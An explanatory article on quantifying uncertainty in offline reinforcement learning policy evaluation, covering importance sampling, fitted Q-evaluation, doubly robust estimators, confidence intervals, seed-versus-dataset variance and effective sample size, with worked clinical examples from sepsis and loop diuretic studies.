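# Uncertainty quantification in offline reinforcement learning: putting calibrated error bars on policy evaluations

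## Background: estimating a policy's value from recorded decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. It usually learns by trial and error in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and researchers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or slow, as in medicine or teaching. New policies must also be tested on recorded data. Before a hospital adopts a new treatment rule, for example, someone has to estimate from old charts how patients would fare under it. This task is called off-policy evaluation (OPE). Its estimates can be badly wrong, so uncertainty quantification tries to put a range around each one that has a known chance of containing the true value.

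### States, actions, rewards and the value of a policy

Loop diuretics are drugs that make the kidneys excrete fluid, and doctors differ on when to start and stop them in patients who are short of breath. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) treated each of 36,570 hospital stays as a series of daily decisions. The *state* $s_t$ is a summary of the patient on day $t$; the researchers compressed 243 features of the chart into 60 possible states. The *action* $a_t$ is the decision, here whether to give a loop diuretic. The *reward* $r_t$ scores the result. It is zero on every day but the last, when it is +100 if the patient was discharged alive and −100 if the patient died. The sequence of states, actions and rewards for one patient is a *trajectory*, or episode, and the largest number of decisions in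 a trajectory is the *horizon* $H$, about eight here.

A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. Clinicians' habits amount to a policy too. They produced the data, so theirs is the *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$, and the rule under evaluation is the *target policy* $\pi$. Its *policy value* is the expected total reward when it makes the decisions from the usual starting states onwards:

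$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the *return* $G$ of a single trajectory. The *discount* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward of 100 that arrives seven days later counts for about 93. Before discounting, a mortality of 6.22% gives a value of 93.78 − 6.22 = 87.56, which is what they report for the clinicians' policy. They report 88.59 for the policy their program learned, or a mortality of 5.70%.

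Many methods also assume that the decisions form a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. That is a strong assumption when a patient is summarized as one of 60 states, and the choice of summary matters a good deal. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used a clustering algorithm to group intensive-care patients with sepsis into 100 states, then learned a treatment policy. When they repeated this from four other random starts of the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

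### Why an average of past outcomes will not do

If the target policy had produced the records, the average of the observed returns would estimate its value, as Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. Testing an image classifier is just as easy, a comparison Jiang and Xie (2025) make in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Every held-out image has a label, so anyone can count any classifier's errors on the same images. A hospital chart, however, records only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened under another.

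Judging a new policy by the patients whose treatment happened to match it can be misleading. Gottesman and colleagues tried a version of this on the sepsis records, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped with its lowest point at zero gap, which seemed to favor the policy. But they got the same shape for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody, and for one of the two drugs the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and that correlation, together with the way the analysis grouped the doses, was enough to produce the U shape.

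Estimating the target policy's value from the records requires assumptions. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, list three for the case of a single decision. *Consistency* means that the recorded reward is the one the recorded action would always have produced for that patient, whatever happened to others. *No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients in the same recorded state, nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No statistical test can establish this, so the assumption rests on what clinicians know about how they choose treatments. The third assumption concerns *overlap*, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would reach. At a minimum, the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take in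 the same state.

An example with one decision is enough to show how the estimators work. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 20% of patients at random, and the target policy would give it to 80%. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The drug raises the chance of survival from 0.50 to 0.75, but the analyst does not know this. The target policy's true value is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70, and the clinicians' is 0.55. In ten recorded cases, three patients got the drug and two of them survived, while seven went without it and four of them survived. The average reward, 0.60, is a reasonable estimate of the clinicians' value but does not estimate the target policy's.

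### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the observed returns and changes how much each one counts. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out several versions for reinforcement learning. Each trajectory gets an *importance weight*, the probability of its recorded actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy:

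$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i G_i, \qquad \hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The first estimator is ordinary importance sampling. The second, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of trajectories. In the example a treated patient has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and an untreated one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so:

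- ordinary: (2 × 4 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.90
- weighted: (2 × 4 + 4 × 0.25) / (3 × 4 + 7 × 0.25) = 9 / 13.75 = 0.65

Ordinary importance sampling is *unbiased*: its average over many repeated datasets equals the true value, provided the behaviour probabilities are right. However, its estimates can vary widely between datasets. The sample here contains three treated patients where one would expect two, and each has a weight of 4. If the third had also survived, the estimate would have been 1.30, an impossible survival rate. The weighted version always stays within the range of the observed returns, but it is somewhat biased. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this kind of bias in its own weighted estimator. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the result is an estimate of the behaviour policy's value. As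 trajectories accumulate, the expected estimate moves towards the target policy's value.

The ratios for successive decisions are multiplied together, so the weights can become very unequal as the horizon lengthens. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies horizon length as the main factor behind poor estimates. Precup and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own time step, since later decisions cannot have affected it. This helps little when the only reward that matters comes at the end.

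In the sepsis records, the possible values ran from −100 to +100, but the unweighted estimators gave results many orders of magnitude outside that range. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The weighted estimates looked sensible, but one of them ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the physicians'. Under that policy, only patients who received no treatment have any weight, and they were less ill to begin with.

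When the behaviour probabilities were not logged, which Fu and colleagues describe as common in practice, estimating them adds another source of error. Lee and colleagues had to estimate theirs from how often clinicians gave the drug in each state, so any error in those frequencies directly affects the weights.

### The direct method

The direct method fits a model to the records and computes the target policy's value from the model. Write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for the predicted return when action $a$ comes first in state $s$ and the target policy decides from then on. Averaging over the $n$ recorded starting states gives

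$$\hat J_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i, a)$$

Suppose the analyst trained a model on a large earlier batch of records but left the drug out of its inputs. The model predicts 0.55 for everyone.

- drug left out: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.55
- drug included, same large batch: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70

With more than one decision there are two common ways to get $\hat Q$. One is to estimate how states follow one another and what rewards they bring, and then to compute or simulate the target policy's returns in that estimated world. The other is *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced. It starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$. In round $k$ it computes for every recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the number

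$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s', a')$$

and then fits $Q_k$ by regressing $y$ on the recorded states and actions. After enough rounds the last $Q_k$ serves as $\hat Q$. If a patient earns no reward today and moves to a state that the current function rates at 0.80 under the target policy, then $y$ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79. The recorded next *action* never enters, which is how the method gets away from the behaviour policy without any weights.

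These estimates vary much less from dataset to dataset, and their main error is bias. If the model cannot represent the truth, more data will not remove that bias. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that its size is generally hard to determine from the data. Sometimes the bias is evident because the estimate is implausible. On the sepsis scale, with discounting, the physicians' 21% mortality is worth about 30 points and zero mortality about 50. The fitted model put the learned policy at around 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Most cases are less obvious. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* evaluated a learned herbal prescription policy with a fitted reward model and lists dependence on that model as a limitation. This dependence matters most for prescriptions that doctors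 rarely or never gave.

### Doubly robust estimators

Doubly robust estimators begin with the direct method's answer and use importance weights to correct it. For one decision, with $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$,

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat Q(s_i, a_i)\right)\right]$$

The bracket on the right holds the model's error on a patient whose outcome is on record. With the model that ignores the drug, the errors add up to 0.35 over the three treated patients and 0.15 over the seven others:

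- correction: (4 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.15) / 10 = 0.14
- estimate: 0.55 + 0.14 = 0.69

Jiang and Li extended this to many decisions by working backwards from the end of each trajectory. At each step, they replace $r_i$ with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the remaining steps. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, their estimator becomes step-by-step importance sampling.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, according to Uehara and colleagues, it converges to the true value if either the model or the behaviour probabilities are right. If the analyst knows the behaviour probabilities and fits the model on separate records, the estimate is unbiased. The weights still add variance, but they multiply the model's errors rather than the returns, and the errors are smaller if the model is good. If both the model and the behaviour probabilities are wrong, the estimate can have both bias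 and variance.

The ten-patient case is simple enough that we can calculate how each estimator would behave over repeated samples of ten new records. The last column shows the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

| Estimator | These ten records | Average over repeated sets of ten | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of outcomes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
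| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Direct method, drug left out | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Doubly robust, same model | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The true value is 0.70. The direct method always misses it by 0.15 but still has the smallest mean squared error in the table. With more than about 32 patients, the doubly robust estimator has a smaller error. If the ten patients had been treated under the target policy, a plain average would have had a standard deviation of 0.14, so even the better off-policy estimators lose a lot of accuracy by using decisions made under a different policy.

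Doubly robust estimation also doesn't make an evaluation reliable when very few trajectories are useful. On the sepsis data, a weighted doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy outperformed the physicians. Gottesman and colleagues warn that this estimator inherits optimistic bias from its model. The apparent advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without the model.

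### Confidence intervals, and three meanings of "coverage"

Lee and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 4.99% to 6.45% for their mortality estimate of 5.70%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, give the standard definition, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. A *confidence interval* is the output of a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a fixed probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The intended probability is the procedure's *nominal level*, here 95%. Its *interval coverage* is the share of repeated datasets in which its intervals actually contain the true value, which can be well below the nominal level, for example 60% instead of 95%.

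Both numbers describe the procedure. The interval from 4.99 to 6.45 either contains the learned policy's true mortality or does not. In an extreme example from Morey and colleagues, a procedure takes two independent measurements of a quantity and reports the interval from minus to plus infinity if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% procedure, yet nobody who sees one of its intervals would give it a 50% chance of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that 95% coverage holds only if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct, which in OPE include the absence of unmeasured confounding.

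An estimate can be wrong for two reasons, and an interval often allows for only one of them. *Sampling error* comes from which patients happen to be in the data, and it shrinks as records accumulate. *Bias* is the gap between the estimator's average over repeated datasets and the truth, and it may not shrink at all. Suppose the analyst refits the model without the drug to each new dataset. Its prediction is then just the survival rate in the data, and the analyst puts the usual 95% interval for a proportion around it. With ten patients, the interval is wide enough to contain the true value, 0.70, in nearly nine datasets out of ten. With a hundred patients it does so in about one out of seven, and with a thousand practically never, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong number. Ordinary importance sampling has the opposite problem. It is unbiased, but its estimates vary so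 much that a valid interval may be too wide to support any decision.

The word "coverage" has three meanings in this literature. Statisticians use it for how often intervals contain the truth. Fu and colleagues speak of coverage of the state-action space, and Jiang and Xie of a coverage condition on the two policies' action probabilities; both concern what the data contain. In work on selective prediction, where a system may decline to answer, coverage is the share of questions it answers. Even when a dataset has excellent coverage in the second sense, intervals computed from it can contain the truth far less often than their stated confidence level. Calling the first *interval coverage*, the second *overlap*, and the third *answer rate* avoids the confusion.

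## Why one number is not enough, and what the error bar should describe

Suppose a clinic's current policy succeeds with half its patients. Its value is 0.50, and the clinic has treated so many people this way that the error in that figure is negligible. Two candidates could replace it. From the clinic's records, an analyst estimates the value of policy A at 0.62 with a standard error of 0.10, and that of policy B at 0.58 with a standard error of 0.02. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated datasets. If the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

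- policy A: 0.62 ± 0.196, or 0.424 to 0.816
- policy B: 0.58 ± 0.039, or 0.541 to 0.619

A has the higher estimate but the weaker case for replacing the current policy. If A's true value were 0.50, about one dataset in nine would give an estimate of 0.62 or more. For B, about one in 30,000 would give an estimate as high as the one observed. A biased method, such as the fitted model that left out the drug, can also produce a small standard error, so the analyst has to rule out bias before preferring B.

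In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about high-stakes uses, where a policy may look better only because of statistical noise. Large standard errors are also common in this field. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *CoinDICE* that settings that need off-policy evaluation usually have little data.

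### When the estimate alone will do

An estimate without an interval can be enough if a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to undo. A shop choosing the order of products on a web page, for example, can take the policy with the higher estimate, watch the sales and switch back next week. Steier (2025) makes a similar distinction for learning algorithms in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. Average performance is a suitable measure where occasional mistakes are tolerable and the system will run for a long time, while a clinical trial or a self-driving car calls for a guarantee. The estimate also matters less if the analyst can briefly try several policies before choosing one, because it then only has to produce a reasonable shortlist.

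Even someone who cares only about the average result may need the standard error. Suppose the true values of earlier candidates averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual formula for combining these earlier results with a new estimate multiplies each apparent gain over 0.50 by 0.05² / (0.05² + SE²), where SE is the standard error. A's gain of 0.12 shrinks to 0.024, while B's gain of 0.08 shrinks only to 0.069, so B now has the higher expected value as well.

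### What the error bar describes

Two reports can both print "0.58 ± 0.04" and mean different things. An error bar in offline reinforcement learning may describe any of these quantities:

| Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one policy, $J(\pi)$ | The dataset | The policy |
| Average value of the policies that an algorithm learns from one dataset | The training seed | The dataset and the algorithm |
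| Return $G$ of one future episode | The starting state, the actions and their results | The policy |
| Difference between two policies, $J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)$ | The dataset | Both policies |

The clinic needs the top row, or the bottom row if the current policy's value is also uncertain. An ordinary confidence interval for a policy value belongs in the top row.

An interval for a single episode is usually much wider than one for the policy's average, and more data will not make it narrow. Each patient at the clinic is either a success (1) or a failure (0), so B's interval of 0.541 to 0.619 contains no result a patient could have. In the loop diuretic study, if mortality under the learned policy really is the estimated 5.70%, predicting "discharged alive" is right for only 94.3% of patients, so a 95% prediction for one patient must also include death. Such prediction intervals need their own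 methods.

### A bar across seeds leaves out the dataset

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it determines things like a neural network's initial weights and the order in which the program reads the data. Researchers often train the same algorithm with several seeds, run each resulting policy in a simulator, and report the mean score with an error bar.

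Write $\pi_{D,\omega}$ for the policy that an algorithm learns from dataset $D$ with seed $\omega$. The variance of its value has two parts:

$$\text{Var}\left[J(\pi_{D,\omega})\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{Var}_\omega\left(J(\pi_{D,\omega}) \mid D\right)\right]}_{\text{between seeds}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[J(\pi_{D,\omega}) \mid D\right]\right)}_{\text{between datasets}}$$

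Repeated training on one dataset measures only the variation between seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 between seeds and 0.08 between datasets. Five seeds give a 95% interval of about ±0.037 around their mean, and a hundred seeds give about ±0.006. Neither calculation uses the 0.08, so neither interval accounts for the variation between datasets.

In practice the dataset can matter a lot. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) used a sepsis simulator, where they could measure each policy's true value. They repeatedly split 1,000 simulated patients at random into training and validation sets. With the same algorithm and settings, different splits produced policies with very different true values, and the off-policy estimates from the validation sets also varied drastically. Nie and colleagues explain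 that high-reward trajectories are often rare, so a split may leave too few of them for training or validation. The spread between splits includes variation that an error bar across seeds doesn't. But it is an imperfect measure of the spread between new full-size datasets, because the splits share many patients and each trains on only part of the records.

*CODS* (2026), a paper on training with a small selected part of a dataset, separates some of these sources. Across four combinations of task and algorithm, the random seed for selecting the data accounted for 17% of the variance in scores, the training seed for 12%, and "dataset/configuration" for the remaining 71%. The 71% mostly seems to reflect differences between tasks, such as a walking robot and a maze, rather than variation from collecting the same dataset again. The 17% is more informative here because it shows that changing which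 records the algorithm sees can matter at least as much as changing the training seed.

Scores also vary because researchers estimate each trained policy's value from a limited number of simulated episodes, so some of the spread between seeds is noise from those episodes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 independent episodes and about 2 with 750. More episodes reduce this noise but not the variation caused by different seeds or datasets.

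### How the field came to report bars across runs

The practice comes from online reinforcement learning, where the program gathers its own experience. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how reliable the field's comparisons between algorithms were at a time when papers typically used three to ten runs per task. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with two to three hours of play per game. Then they drew small sets of these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. The median score across games varied enough between sets to put published rankings in doubt. Reliable medians needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought were plenty.

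Few laboratories can afford that, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals from a *stratified bootstrap*. The analyst resamples each task's runs with replacement, drawing as many as there were originally, and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these scores form the 95% interval. For the overall score they recommended the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all the run scores, which needs fewer runs than the median. They tested the intervals by drawing 10,000 small sets from 200 runs of one algorithm. With ten runs per set, coverage was close to the nominal level, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

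In online reinforcement learning, each new run also collects new data, so an error bar across runs includes variation in the data. In offline reinforcement learning, every run uses the same dataset, so the same bootstrap across runs leaves out that variation.

Offline papers have nevertheless kept bars across runs. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark with a fixed dataset for each task, gives standard deviations over eight seeds, or four when the inputs are images. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows that protocol, with 750 episodes behind each seed's score. Five seeds are also common:

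- *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives standard deviations.
- *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives standard errors, with only 10 episodes per trained model on some tasks and 100 on others.
- *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its bars as "initialization or sampling variability" of repeated training runs.

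Some papers do give confidence intervals. *ACSAC* (2026) reports 95% intervals for four seeds and for eight. On one hard task, the interval for the success rate after offline training was 5–12% with four seeds and 5–10% with eight. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) uses the stratified bootstrap with five seeds and describes the interval as measuring sensitivity to both tasks and seeds. But it resamples only the seeds within each task, so the interval does not show how the result would change with other tasks.

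Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. *SEAR* (2026) reproduces a checklist that asks authors to name the source of variation and to state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The difference is large with five seeds. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), the new method scores 37.79 ± 16.11 on one simulated hopping task, where 16.11 is the standard deviation and the standard error is 7.2. A 95% interval for the mean is about ±20, using the t-distribution because there are only five runs. The paper sensibly does not claim that its method's returns are uniformly better than those of its competitors.

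Five seeds are often too few even for questions about seeds. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms, the standard formula for the number of seeds each one needs is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $\alpha$ the accepted rate of false alarms, $1-\beta$ the chance of detecting a real difference, and each $z$ the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning in the post-training of AI models, uses $\sigma$ = 0.05 and calculates that 16 seeds are needed to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Offline algorithms can vary as much between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variances averaging 0.001 to 0.006 as small, but the corresponding standard deviations are roughly 3 to 8 percentage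 points.

Error bars across seeds usually leave out the effect of tuning as well. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many researchers choose an algorithm's settings by testing policies in the simulator but don't report how many tests they ran. They propose including this tuning in the evaluation. For each algorithm and task, they trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings. They then simulated 500 tuning rounds, in each of which they drew eight of these policies, tried them for a limited number of episodes and kept the one that seemed best. Their 95% intervals describe the results of those rounds, and so include the effect of picking a policy from noisy returns. The rounds still reuse the same 20 policies and the same dataset.

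### The difference between two policies

Whoever decides whether to replace a policy needs to know how much better the new one is. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, apply this to recommendation systems, where each recommendation is a single decision. Both policies' values come from the same records, so their errors tend to move together:

$$\text{Var}(\hat J_1 - \hat J_2) = \text{Var}(\hat J_1) + \text{Var}(\hat J_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat J_1, \hat J_2)$$

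In the earlier drug example, clinicians treat 20% of patients and the target policy would treat 80%. Suppose a second policy would treat 70%, and the true values of the two policies are 0.70 and 0.675, respectively. With 1,000 patients, ordinary importance sampling has standard errors of 0.044 and 0.038, so the two 95% intervals mostly overlap. But both estimates depend on the same few treated patients, and their correlation is above 0.99, so the standard error of the difference is only 0.007. A typical 95% interval for the difference is 0.025 ± 0.013, which excludes zero.

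Overlapping intervals do not show that two policies are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between the two. For problems with many decisions, *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how a policy's visits to each state differ from a reference policy's, and uses those deviations to estimate the difference in value directly.

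Even with shared data, however, the estimates do not settle the choice between A and B. The estimated difference is only 0.04, and its standard error is between 0.08 and 0.12 whatever the correlation, because A's error is so much larger than B's. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an interval for the difference between two policies, but it requires that the policies not be too similar, since the variance falls to zero when they are identical and the normal approximation breaks down. If the analyst picked the two policies because they had the best estimates among many, the selection adds an optimistic bias that none of these formulas removes.

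### One side or two, and at what level

To replace the current policy, the clinic needs evidence that the new one is worth more than 0.50. A *one-sided lower bound* $L$, computed from the data so that $\Pr(L \le J(\pi)) \ge 1-\delta$, provides that evidence if it exceeds 0.50. Under the normal approximation, a 95% lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, which gives 0.456 for A and 0.547 for B. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval with equal tails is stricter, because it is a 97.5% lower bound.

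The upper end is useful for other decisions. A's upper end of 0.816 suggests that collecting more data about A may be worthwhile, whereas an upper end below 0.50 would justify dropping a candidate. A two-sided interval suits a published result because readers may have either decision in mind. Dai and colleagues compute the two ends by separate optimizations, so an analyst can use either one alone. Checking each end separately also helps, because a two-sided method can have 95% coverage while all its misses are lower ends above the true value, which is the dangerous error for the clinic.

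The usual 95% is a convention, and the costs of the two possible mistakes can suggest a better level. Let $c_w$ be the cost of switching to a worse policy, $c_m$ the cost of passing up a better one, and $p$ the probability that the new policy is worse. Switching has an expected cost of $p\,c_w$ and staying has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_m$, so the clinic should switch if

$$p < \frac{c_m}{c_m + c_w}$$

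A confidence level is not in general a probability about one particular policy. But if the analyst starts with no preference among possible values and the estimate is normal, the rule is equivalent to requiring a lower bound above 0.50 with $\delta = c_m/(c_m+c_w)$:

| $c_w / c_m$ | One-sided level | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.536 | 0.563 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.492 | 0.554 |
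| 19 | 95% | 0.456 | 0.547 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.387 | 0.533 |

By this calculation, 95% is right when a harmful switch is 19 times as bad as a missed improvement. A passes only if the ratio is below about 7.7. The calculation treats the harm from each mistake as fixed, although a much worse policy does more harm than a slightly worse one. The result also depends on the starting assumption. If we start from the earlier experience that candidates cluster around 0.50, the probability that A is worse rises from 0.115 to about 0.30, and A fails even at a ratio of 4.

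A stricter confidence level also requires more data. In the general formula Steier gives for learning a near-optimal policy, the number of episodes grows with $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall from the best policy. Going from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as many episodes, while halving the tolerated shortfall takes four times as many. The clinic should fix the level before it sees the estimates. A passes at 85% and fails at 90%, so an analyst who chooses the level afterwards can decide whether A passes.

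## Checking whether the data can support an interval

Standard software will compute a confidence interval from almost any dataset, even one that has no information about the target policy. Before trusting a standard error like those of policies A and B, the analyst has to check how much information the records contain about the target policy.

### Ten decisions with two options each

Suppose every trajectory has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the behaviour policy chooses between them by a fair coin toss. Returns range from 0 to 1, and there are 1,000 trajectories. The target policy always takes the first action. A trajectory in which all ten actions match then has an importance weight of $(1/0.5)^{10}$ = 1,024, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. The probability that no trajectory matches is

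$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38$$

In that case all the weighted returns are zero, so ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of 0, even though the policy's true value could be 0.9. The usual t-interval runs from 0 to 0 because the weighted returns don't vary, and a bootstrap interval does too because resampling zeros produces only zeros.

In another 37% of datasets, exactly one trajectory matches. If its return is 0.8, the estimate is 0.82 and the 95% t-interval runs from −0.79 to 2.43, which includes every possible value. Bounds that allow for the largest possible weight avoid the false precision of the first case, but they are also very wide here.

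A softer target policy takes the first action with probability 0.75. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5, so the largest possible weight is $1.5^{10}$ ≈ 57.7, and every trajectory has a nonzero weight.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) converts a set of unequal weights into a number of equally weighted trajectories:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

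CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The ESS equals $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single trajectory has all the weight. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) traces the idea to survey sampling and suggests using it to judge whether the large-sample approximations behind ordinary intervals are appropriate. The ESS depends only on the weights, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out, so it does not show whether the heavily weighted trajectories also have unusual returns.

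Correct weights average 1 over repeated datasets, so the ESS to expect is roughly $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. For the softer policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \left(\frac{1.5^2 + 0.5^2}{2}\right)^{10} = 1.25^{10} \approx 9.3, \qquad \text{ESS} \approx \frac{1000}{9.3} \approx 107$$

The same calculation for other target policies, again with 1,000 trajectories, gives:

| Probability of the first action | Largest weight, 10 steps | Mean squared weight, 10 steps | ESS, 10 steps | ESS, 20 steps |
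|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 905 | 820 |
| 0.75 | 57.7 | 9.3 | 107 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 357 | 141 | 7 | below 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | below 1 |

This exponential loss is called the *curse of horizon*, a name that *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) credits to Liu and colleagues (2018). Jiang and Xie's error bound for importance sampling includes the largest one-step ratio raised to the power $H$. The bound stays moderate only if that ratio is about $1 + 1/H$, as in the top row, where the target policy barely differs from the behaviour policy.

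The ESS computed from a dataset can be too high, because the trajectories with the largest weights are rare and may be missing. When the softer policy is extended to 30 steps, $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ falls to 1.2, yet in about half of all datasets the observed weights would give an ESS of 15 or more. The average weight helps to detect this problem. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that it is close to 1, and in those datasets it would typically be between 0.5 and 0.8. The average weight isn't enough by itself either. When one trajectory matches the deterministic policy, the average weight is 1.02 but the ESS is only 1.

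### Two medical datasets with poor overlap

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300 for the difference. The test set had 500 patients and about ten decisions per patient, but by the end of the stay the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight.

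With so few useful patients, the estimate depends mostly on the FQE models, which Pei and colleagues held fixed when they computed the interval. FQE alone agreed with the doubly robust estimate, which they found reassuring, but both use the same fitted models, so a shared error would produce the same agreement. The estimated value of 0.881 also looks too high. If stays kept their current average length, discounting would limit the value to about 0.92 even with no deaths, so 0.881 implies a mortality of roughly 2%, compared with 15.2% in the test set.

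Pei and colleagues also limited each one-step ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. If the fitted behaviour probabilities are about right, the ratios average 1, so at most 5% can exceed 20, and over 40% must have been below 1/20. For those decisions, the learned policy would have made the clinicians' choice less than a twentieth as often as the clinicians did.

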